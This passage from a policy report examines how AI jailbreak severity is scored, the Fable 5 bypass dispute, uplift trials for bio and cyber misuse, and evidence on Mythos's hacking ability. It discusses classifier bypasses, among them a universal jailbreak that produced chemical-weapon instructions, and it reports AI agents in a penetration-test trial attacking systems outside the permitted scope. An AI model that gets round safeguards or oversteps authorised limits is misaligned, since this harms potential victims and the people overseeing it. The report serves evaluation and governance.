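When a developer learns of a new bypass, it has to decide quickly whether to retrain a classifier, notify the government or do nothing. A limit on attackers' total success is too coarse for that decision. At the start of July 2026, as Fable 5 came back online, Anthropic published a draft scale for this purpose, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and relies heavily on the marginal standard.

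### What Fable 5 is supposed to block

Along with the scale, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers are for. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a client's defences by attacking them, "high-uplift" vulnerability finding | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
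| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing updates, analysing malware | Allow |

Finding vulnerabilities appears in two categories and counts as "high-uplift" only if other widely available models can't easily find the same flaws. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better for Fable 5 to find it too, so that someone can fix it. Anthropic is stricter about exploits because attackers can sometimes build one from a public report of a flaw or from the update that fixes it.

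This line is sensible in principle but hard for a classifier to apply. When a user asks for a code review, nobody knows yet which flaws the code contains, let alone whether Kimi would find them. Anthropic also uses a second test, blocking the discovery of very complex flaws that usually only top human experts can find. The two tests will conflict once several public models can find such flaws, because a flaw could then be beyond nearly every human and still not count as high-uplift.

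### The four axes

Anthropic scores a bypass on four axes. The first two measure what the bypass gives an attacker, and the other two how soon it could become a real problem.

| Axis | Question | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond existing tools? | 0 if existing tools do the same job | 4 if the output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
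| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack does it work on? | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to get from the known technique to an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | 0 if it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full score if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

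Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of expertise. A bypass might give an experienced hacker a working attack, but only after someone who knows the model's quirks spends a day rewording the prompt. That bypass would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers capability gain. If the model reports 50 flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify the three.

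Anthropic asks whether the output is useful to experts "and not only novices". That test suits rare, devastating attacks, but novices can also do a lot of damage because there are so many of them. For Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues estimated that nearly three-quarters of the added harm came from the two least sophisticated tiers of attacker. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attack requires. This reading would cover novices much better, and Anthropic should make it explicit in the next draft.

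### From four scores to a level

The grader adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). In the examples Mitchell reports, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a harmless database exercise from common tutorials is CJS-0.

Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below it, so it makes sense to add the scores. Adding points multiplies the underlying quantities, such as the gain per attack and the number of targets. For example, if each point tripled the danger, two points on one axis and one on another would make it 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as great.

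Two rules modify the total. First, if capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. This follows from the multiplication, since a technique that adds nothing to one attack also adds nothing to 10,000. Second, a grader may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: a single output is severe enough by itself, the weakness will take a long time to fix, or the bypass makes the risk much worse when combined with other unfixed bypasses.

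The zero rule makes the score very sensitive to small judgments. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4. A public, effortless bypass that works on every kind of attack but adds nothing is CJS-0. If the grader decides that it adds a little, its total is 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13 out of 16. A confidential technique that gives expert-level help with every kind of attack, after moderate effort, gets only 4 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 10. Whether the first bypass ranks above or below the second therefore depends on whether the grader scores a small gain as 0 or 1, and small gains are the hardest to measure.

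### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic's example of a moving baseline is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep logs. A bypass that got a model to find this flaw would have scored high on capability gain in December 2021 but would score zero today, so its severity level would drop to CJS-0 even though the model does the same thing.

The 2021 Log4Shell flaw shows why graders need the power to raise a severity level. A bypass that only helped someone find Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, and it would also score zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter kept the bypass confidential. Its total score could be low even though the flaw put systems worldwide at risk. Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that justifies a higher level, but it leaves the decision to the grader.

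A rival scale leaves out the baseline. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a bypass out of 10 with this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *R* + 0.3 × *F*)

*V* is the share of vendors whose models a technique affects, *M* is the share of models it affects, *R* is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and *F* is the quality of the answers. In 0DIN's worked example, a technique scores 6.95 if it affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects, and produces answers of 80% quality.

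A bypass that found only Log4Shell, in one of those ten models, would score 3.65 even with perfect answers, and it would score the same today as in 2021. A prompt that got every model to repeat public tutorials on every subject could score 10. 0DIN's score helps compare how well bypasses work, but a government deciding whether to withdraw a model would learn very little from it.

### The Fable 5 finding, scored twice

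The CJS scale didn't exist when the government imposed its export controls. The illustrative scores below apply the scale to Amazon's finding after the fact, first using Anthropic's account and then the administration's. Neither side assigned these scores.

| Axis | Anthropic's account | The administration's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models could do the same | 4, because the public got Mythos's full cyber abilities |
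| Breadth | Not scored | High, because those abilities cover many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Unclear, because officials described no actual attack |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Anywhere from 0 to the full score |
| Level | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The discoverability score is so uncertain because the workaround could fall at either end of Anthropic's axis. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found it. If all six found it independently within days of the launch, it could be scored as if it were public. But if all six were trusted reporters who kept the details confidential, it would score zero. Anthropic needs to say whether independent discovery or confidentiality takes priority.

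The capability gain score of zero, based on Anthropic's account, is less certain than it looks because Anthropic didn't publish how often the other models succeeded. If Fable 5 found the flaws much more reliably than they did, the score would be above zero.

The two accounts are at opposite ends of the scale because they make different factual claims about how much capability the bypass adds. Agreeing on the scale in advance wouldn't have settled this, but it would have shown both sides which test to run. Someone needed to try Amazon's technique on much harder code and publish the success rates for Fable 5 and its rivals.

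### Does the zero rule give the marginal standard a veto?

Anthropic prohibits ransomware regardless of what else is available, which is an absolute rule. Suppose a bypass gets Fable 5 to write ransomware that is no better than what criminals already share. The safeguard has failed at one of its main purposes, but the capability gain is zero, so the scale as drafted rates the bypass CJS-0, the same level as the database exercise from a tutorial.

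A grader probably could not use discretion to raise that level. Anthropic says that scoring stops at zero, and it describes raising a level only as an adjustment to the total from all four axes. This is a problem for bypasses that are dangerous only in combination. One technique might get past the refusal training but not the classifiers, while another does the reverse. Neither gives an attacker anything alone, so each would be CJS-0, although together they might unlock everything. Anthropic lists dangerous combinations as a reason to raise a level, but under a literal reading, scoring for these two would stop before a grader could do so.

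There is still a good case for the rule. Because Fable 5 has a wide safety margin, people will constantly find ways to get harmless requests through, and engineers who treat each one as an emergency will have less time for dangerous bypasses. Two changes would keep this benefit. A level of zero could be provisional until someone has tried the technique on a standard set of harder tasks, and graders could raise a level from zero when bypasses combine. The marginal standard would still decide most cases, but graders would have better evidence when applying it.

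### What software security learned from its own scores

Anthropic compares the standard it wants with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave software makers, security teams and regulators a common language. But organisations also used the scores to decide which flaws to repair first, and Resilient Cyber cites research which found that prioritising by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing flaws at random.

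The usual score, the base score, doesn't reflect whether anyone is attacking the flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected computer. Suppose a company has time to repair one of two flaws this month. The first has a score of 9.8 and would cost the company $10 million if attackers used it, but the chance of that is 0.1%. The second has a score of 6.5 and would cost $1 million, with a 20% chance. The expected loss is $10,000 from the first and $200,000 from the second, so the company should repair the second, despite its lower score.

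The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) supplies the missing probability. It uses over 1,400 pieces of information about each flaw to estimate the chance that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. But EPSS doesn't account for how much harm the flaw would do to a particular organisation. A list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) also helps, although it includes a flaw only after someone has confirmed an attack.

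Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces a single severity score with a series of questions whose answers determine how urgently to act. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has adopted it in place of repair deadlines based on CVSS. Resilient Cyber approves, but notes that the data needed to answer the questions is often incomplete.

CJS is better than a CVSS base score in one respect, because it scores ease of weaponization and discoverability, which both affect how likely criminals are to use a bypass. These scores are still only guesses about future use. None of the four axes records whether anyone is already using the bypass, though Anthropic clearly thinks this matters. Its example of a bypass that requires immediate action is one that someone is actively using to devastate power grids or banks.

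AI developers can check whether a bypass is being used more easily than most software makers can. A company that runs a model on its own servers can search its logs for a reported technique and count the accounts that have tried it. Anthropic could publish that count alongside the CJS level, much as security teams use KEV alongside CVSS. A search that found nothing wouldn't prove that nobody had used the technique, since it might miss a reworded version. Open-weight models have no central log to search.

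CJS also gives too little weight to the consequences of an attack, mentioning severe ones only in its description of the top score for capability gain. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and analysing the consequences, and argues that tests of a model's hacking ability cover only the first part and some of the second. Resilient Cyber makes the related point that severity depends on where the model is running, since a bypass that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in a model that can change a company's live systems by itself. Users would have to adjust the score for this themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never did so for CVSS.

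### Who should own the scale?

The scale has already begun to spread beyond Anthropic. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The Forum was already sympathetic to a moving baseline, having warned in February in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that today's advanced capability may become commonplace defensive practice.

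The Forum's proposal has a broader industry base than Anthropic's draft. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic had not named Meta or OpenAI as partners for its own draft. However, membership doesn't commit a company to using the scale, and Meserole's list doesn't include the maker of Grok, the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's tests.

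If an industry body owns a severity scale, the companies being graded still own it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS, but note that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to boast that their models withstand outside testing. The rule against lowering a level offers only limited protection, because a developer can still be strict when scoring capability gain, and a zero there ends the scoring.

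CVSS has a more independent owner, the non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, according to Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. Resilient Cyber recommends moving the AI scale to a similar body, and favours OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Resilient Cyber's author acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as from the standards agency NIST, the NSA and the bank JP Morgan.

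*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would give the government the main role. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies would set hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities, and test them against real incidents. These levels would apply to models rather than bypasses. Putting the government in charge would remove the commercial incentive to understate severity. But in the Fable 5 dispute, officials imposed controls without publishing the evidence for them, which is a reason for caution.

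Who applies the scale probably matters more than who writes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer. They model it on CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. A year earlier, Longpre and Appel (2025) proposed a similar centre in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, partly because researchers often report a flaw to only one developer when it affects several.

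A clearinghouse would be especially useful for scoring capability gain, because it could run the same task on several companies' models and publish the success rates. It would need money and access from those companies, which might not cooperate. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal bypass that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Until a clearinghouse exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal a developer's grade to an independent expert. If the developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the decision would count in published statistics.

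## Controlled trials of whether AI helps people do harm

An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps the people using it. Researchers give the model to some people and not to others, and compare how well they do. Running the same task on several models shows only what each model can do. A model might be able to explain why an experiment failed and still be little use to a beginner who can't describe what went wrong.

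### How an uplift trial works

Participants stand in for a type of attacker, most often a novice. Researchers randomly assign each participant to a treatment group, which gets a model plus ordinary resources such as a search engine, or to a control group, which gets only the ordinary resources. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a hacking contest in which about 73% of the AI-assisted teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. But teams had signed up for one category or the other, so the AI-assisted teams may just have been more motivated.

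A trial's control group provides the baseline, so researchers can observe how people do without the model being tested instead of estimating it, as they must in a risk model. What the control group is allowed to use determines what the trial measures. If its members may use only the web, the trial measures uplift over a world without AI. To measure what one more model would add, researchers would have to let the control group use the best model that is already public.

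Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also having the model do the task alone. If the model does as well alone as with a person, the person is only passing on its output.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a proxy task, a safe task that needs similar skills. Participants might break into a practice network, or write an attack plan that nobody will carry out. Graders score the work without knowing which group produced it, and the researchers compare the groups' success rates, quality of work or speed.

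A trial can understate uplift if people in the control group secretly use AI, a threat listed in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 30% with one. If a fifth of the control group cheats, 14% of that group will succeed, and the measured uplift will be 16 percentage points instead of 20.

### Biology on paper

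The first trials found little evidence that AI helps people plan biological attacks or do related tasks. In 2024 the research institute RAND published a study in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with a 2023 model and some with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the model made no difference, a gap at least as large would occur by chance about 64% of the time. The same year as the RAND study, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to half of a group of 100 biology experts and students, and the gains were small and also not statistically significant.

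Anthropic's 2025 trial was also small, with groups of 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined, so it evidently didn't count OpenAI's earlier study.

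Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests, included two more trials. In one, participants wrote protocols for a virology task. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the card, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5, the oldest of the three models. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview probably did help more, but participants had more failures with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that chance alone can produce a difference of about one failure. The other trial used a catastrophic biological scenario, and graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

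Anthropic has since shifted its attention away from novices. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain known weapons. Its newer tests measure whether a model can replace or speed up experts. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which trials with beginners can't test.

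The largest gains on computer-based tasks come from a trial run outside the companies that make the models. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had tried, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The trial wasn't fully randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order.

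The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar figure. Models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus from scratch, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Following a protocol is harder than writing one, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices do the physical work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came in for 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless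 one used in gene therapy. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions.

The 76 people in the control group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, though four later admitted to occasional AI use. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before handing them over so that the graders couldn't tell which group a sample came from.

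The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference on this measure.

The other results slightly favored the model group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added afterwards, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

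That is far below the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found on written tasks with models from about the same time. The measures differ, but the kind of work probably explains most of the gap. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because watching someone handle the equipment helps.

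Five beginners in the control group completed the core tasks with only the internet to help them. Under the marginal standard, their success is part of the baseline, so it doesn't count against the models, but someone who judges by a fixed limit might find it alarming. It doesn't show that any of the five could have made a dangerous virus, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and let people do them separately.

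### Breaking into computers

Few randomised trials of hacking exist, and the three main ones are all from 2026.

The largest trial, which RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute, found small and uncertain gains. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 people attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. Half of the participants could use 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical skills. The estimates were generally not statistically significant.

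Novices who completed a challenge finished 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that figure is hard to interpret because it leaves out everyone who failed. AI helped most on the first questions of each attack, so it may have mainly got people started and kept them from giving up.

Half of the people with AI also ran into refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured models whose safeguards were partly working, so an attacker with a reliable bypass might have gained more. The result also became outdated quickly. By June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that newer models working as agents solved each of the same challenges in under an hour.

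*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help with reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. In the trial, 24 novices and 24 experts each attempted two puzzles, with AI help on one chosen at random. The help raised the novices' rate of understanding by about 98%, to the experts' level. The experts gained little, and the AI sometimes hindered them by reporting vulnerabilities that didn't exist. The models tested are outdated too, since *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) found that the best agents now match top humans on the same puzzles without human help.

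The most recent trial found much larger gains. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people for an eight-hour penetration test, an authorised attack on a network to find its weaknesses. They paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent, Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They chose that model partly because it rarely refuses requests during authorised testing. They also ran the agent once by itself, so the trial has all three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

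| | People alone | People with the agent | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got into the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Attacked systems outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, though the highest score overall, 158, went to someone working without AI. The share who got into the internal network was 50 percentage points higher with the agent, but with only 20 people per group the size of that gain is uncertain. A rough 95% interval, ignoring the pairing, runs from 24 to 76 points. Even 24 points would be a large gain for an attacker. The agent alone found many weaknesses on the network's outer edge but never got further in, so the people were contributing something.

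Attacking systems outside the permitted scope is a serious fault in a hired tester. A criminal has no permitted scope, so this might not matter, except that it could make the attack easier to notice.

It is hard to tell why these gains were so much larger than RAND's, because Yu and colleagues used different participants and tasks as well as a newer model that refused less and could run commands itself. But a government that relied on the RAND result in late 2026 would probably underestimate how much current agents help attackers.

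### When is a gain "material"?

A large trial can detect a gain too small to matter, so researchers need a rule for deciding which gains matter. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or worked at Amazon, propose one for trials in which experts grade plans to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They call uplift material if it is statistically significant and is at least 10% of the grading scale.

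Both conditions must hold in two comparisons. The first is between people who write a plan using the model from the start and people who write one using only a search engine. The second is between each person's plan, written without the model on one day, and their revision of it using the model on another day.

In one trial of an unreleased Amazon model, 527 participants planned attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, planned how to smuggle material. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then gave the model further safety training and updated its filters, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

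In the same trial, Gupta and colleagues also asked whether the model gave instruction as good as that of an experienced teacher with a PhD, regardless of what else was available. They set the limit at 10% of plans, and the model exceeded it in all four fields, with rates from 19% to 69%. The model would therefore have failed in every field under this absolute standard, though it failed only in the radiological field under the marginal test.

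The rule for material uplift is probably too lenient for catastrophic attacks. One of the scales is the estimated chance, from 0 to 100%, that a plan would cause mass casualties. If a model raised that chance from 1% to 9%, the attack would be nine times as likely to succeed, but the gain would not count because it is under 10 points. The rule also requires significance in both comparisons, with a correction for the number of measures, which makes real gains easier to miss. It is therefore better suited to confirming that a model is dangerous than to showing that one is safe.

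### What a null result shows

A null result means that a trial found no statistically significant difference. The trial may have been too small to detect an effect, but people often read a null result as proof that the model doesn't help. A trial's power is the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size.

Suppose a trial has ten people in each group, and the model triples the true success rate from 10% to 30%. The researchers use a two-sided Fisher's exact test, with the risk of a false positive capped at the usual 5%.

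1. The chance that nobody in the control group succeeds is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.
2. In that case, at least five of the ten people with the model must succeed for the difference to be significant. The chance of that is about 15%.
3. The chance of both is 0.35 × 0.15, or about 5%.
4. If one person in the control group succeeds, seven with the model must do so. That is very unlikely, and together with all the remaining combinations it adds less than half a percentage point.

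The trial's power is therefore about 6%, meaning it would miss a real tripling about 94 times in 100. Graded scores give more information than pass-or-fail results, so a trial as small as Anthropic's can detect a large difference in the quality of plans but could easily miss a moderate one.

Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous gain is worse than a false alarm. Detecting the same tripling then takes about 98 people per group, compared with about 60 at 80% power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would allow only a 0.5% risk of a false alarm for new claims about cause and effect. Meeting both requirements takes about 149 people per group. For a decision about releasing a model, the 95% power requirement seems more important, since a false alarm usually means more testing or a delay.

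Hard tasks need even larger trials. If only 1% of people succeed without a model, detecting a fivefold increase with 95% power takes about 470 people per group.

Hong and colleagues had this problem. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

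To show that a model is safe, researchers need to rule out a harmful gain. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers state beforehand how large a gain would matter and then check whether the data exclude it. Hong and colleagues' main result would have passed such a test if the limit had been a tripling of the success rate, but not if it had been a doubling.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from a pilot that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. It favors recording what people get wrong at each step, and argues that nobody currently needs a single go or no-go answer from such a study. Step-by-step records are a good idea, and Hong and colleagues learned more from theirs than from their main measure. But releasing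 a model is a go or no-go decision, and so was shutting down Fable 5. Without a comparison between groups, the records also can't show which mistakes the model prevented.

### Average volunteers and determined attackers

Most volunteers don't get everything they could out of a model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who were using models, so the novices must have been ignoring good answers or asking poor questions. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photo to one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, notes that results also depend on whether participants get training, several models to check against each other, and versions without safeguards. A trial should provide all three if it is meant to find the worst case, but not if it is meant to predict what typical beginners will do, although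 typical beginners are getting better at using AI.

Trials also take so long that the models are often out of date when the results appear. Hong and colleagues published theirs six months after the last session. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, which are much cheaper to collect. This might work for written tasks, but in the laboratory trial the models' strong biology scores poorly predicted how much they helped.

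Proxy tasks also differ from real attacks. Real attackers can spend months on a project rather than two days, but they also have to find their own materials and avoid the police. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether results on a proxy predict results on similar tasks, and give the example of requiring the proxy to explain more than 25% of the variation. A proxy could meet that threshold and still leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained, making it a weak basis for predictions about weapons.

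The hardest problem is that the most able and determined attackers are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 would-be attackers are unusually able and determined. A model raises their chance of success from 10% to 60% and does nothing for the other 990, who always fail. The expected number of successful attacks rises from one to six. But if researchers drew 75 people per group from this population, each group would on average include fewer than one of the ten, and the trial would almost certainly detect no effect. Researchers can deliberately recruit skilled people, as Basque and colleagues did, but they can't easily recruit people willing to spend a year on an attack.

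The published evidence is also thin and possibly unrepresentative. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed the field in January 2026 and found a "concerning lack" of research. The existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials and discussed 16 studies with them, on both harmful and harmless uses of AI. The median study had 110 participants. Three of the studies will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons. If researchers are more likely to withhold alarming results than reassuring ones, published studies understate how much models help attackers.

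## Evidence on AI's uplift to cyber attackers

Controlled trials lag behind the newest models, so more current evidence on hacking comes from tests of the models themselves and from records of real attacks. A test can compare two models on the same task, but usually nobody is defending the target. The targets in attack records are real, but the records rarely show what the attackers would have managed without AI.

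### How far ahead was Mythos?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it described a leap in the model's ability to find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, only the leap in writing exploits is clear.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and drew a trend line through the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Critics who saw little difference between the two models weren't necessarily wrong, because some had results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and both models scored close to the maximum on many of the older benchmarks.

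Under the marginal standard, the uplift from releasing a leading model shrinks as rival models catch up. If the trend had continued, other leading models would have caught up with Mythos Preview around November, so releasing it to everyone in April would have given attackers its exploit-writing skills about seven months early. That early access could still have done a lot of damage.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. No benchmark could any longer measure how well the best models find flaws in source code, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so these organisations were probably also searching much harder. If a company triples its spending on searches and finds three times as many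 flaws, the new model may be no better than the old one. Testing this would require running both models on the same code with the same budget.

Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. The uplift over those earlier checks was close to zero. Curl is an extreme case, because few companies have checked their own software as thoroughly.

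Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview finds flaws about as well as an elite security researcher, but that earlier models were already very good at it. Its practical advantage over them is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. That could matter a great deal to an attacker who lacks the expertise to tell real flaws from false ones.

### Small models and the same flaws

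Stanislav Fort works at AISLE, a startup whose AI system finds and repairs vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased in its announcement. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, including the smallest model, which costs 11 cents per million tokens (words or parts of words). Only one fully explained a subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

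The usual objection is that Fort had already done the hard part. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares the models' task to telling a needle from a single straw rather than finding one in a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the dispute, agrees and adds that the models got hints about what to look for. In the FreeBSD test, for example, Fort gave them a fairly strong hint by saying that one of the lengths the code relied on came from outside the computer.

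A follow-up test supports the objection. Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small blocks of code) and 10 of them are flawed. A model that catches all 10 but also flags two-thirds of the sound ones raises about 6,670 alarms, of which only 1 in 667 is real. The false-alarm rate across a whole program would probably be lower, because repaired code looks much more like flawed code than most code does. But even a 1% rate would produce about ten false alarms for every real flaw.

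Fort acknowledges that his tests don't show small models finding and exploiting flaws by themselves. He argues that the system around the model matters more than the model itself, because the system can choose which code to examine and discard false alarms. He replied in the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* that AISLE's full system is sometimes better than Mythos at finding unknown flaws in heavily checked software. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it has also found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, using a range of models.

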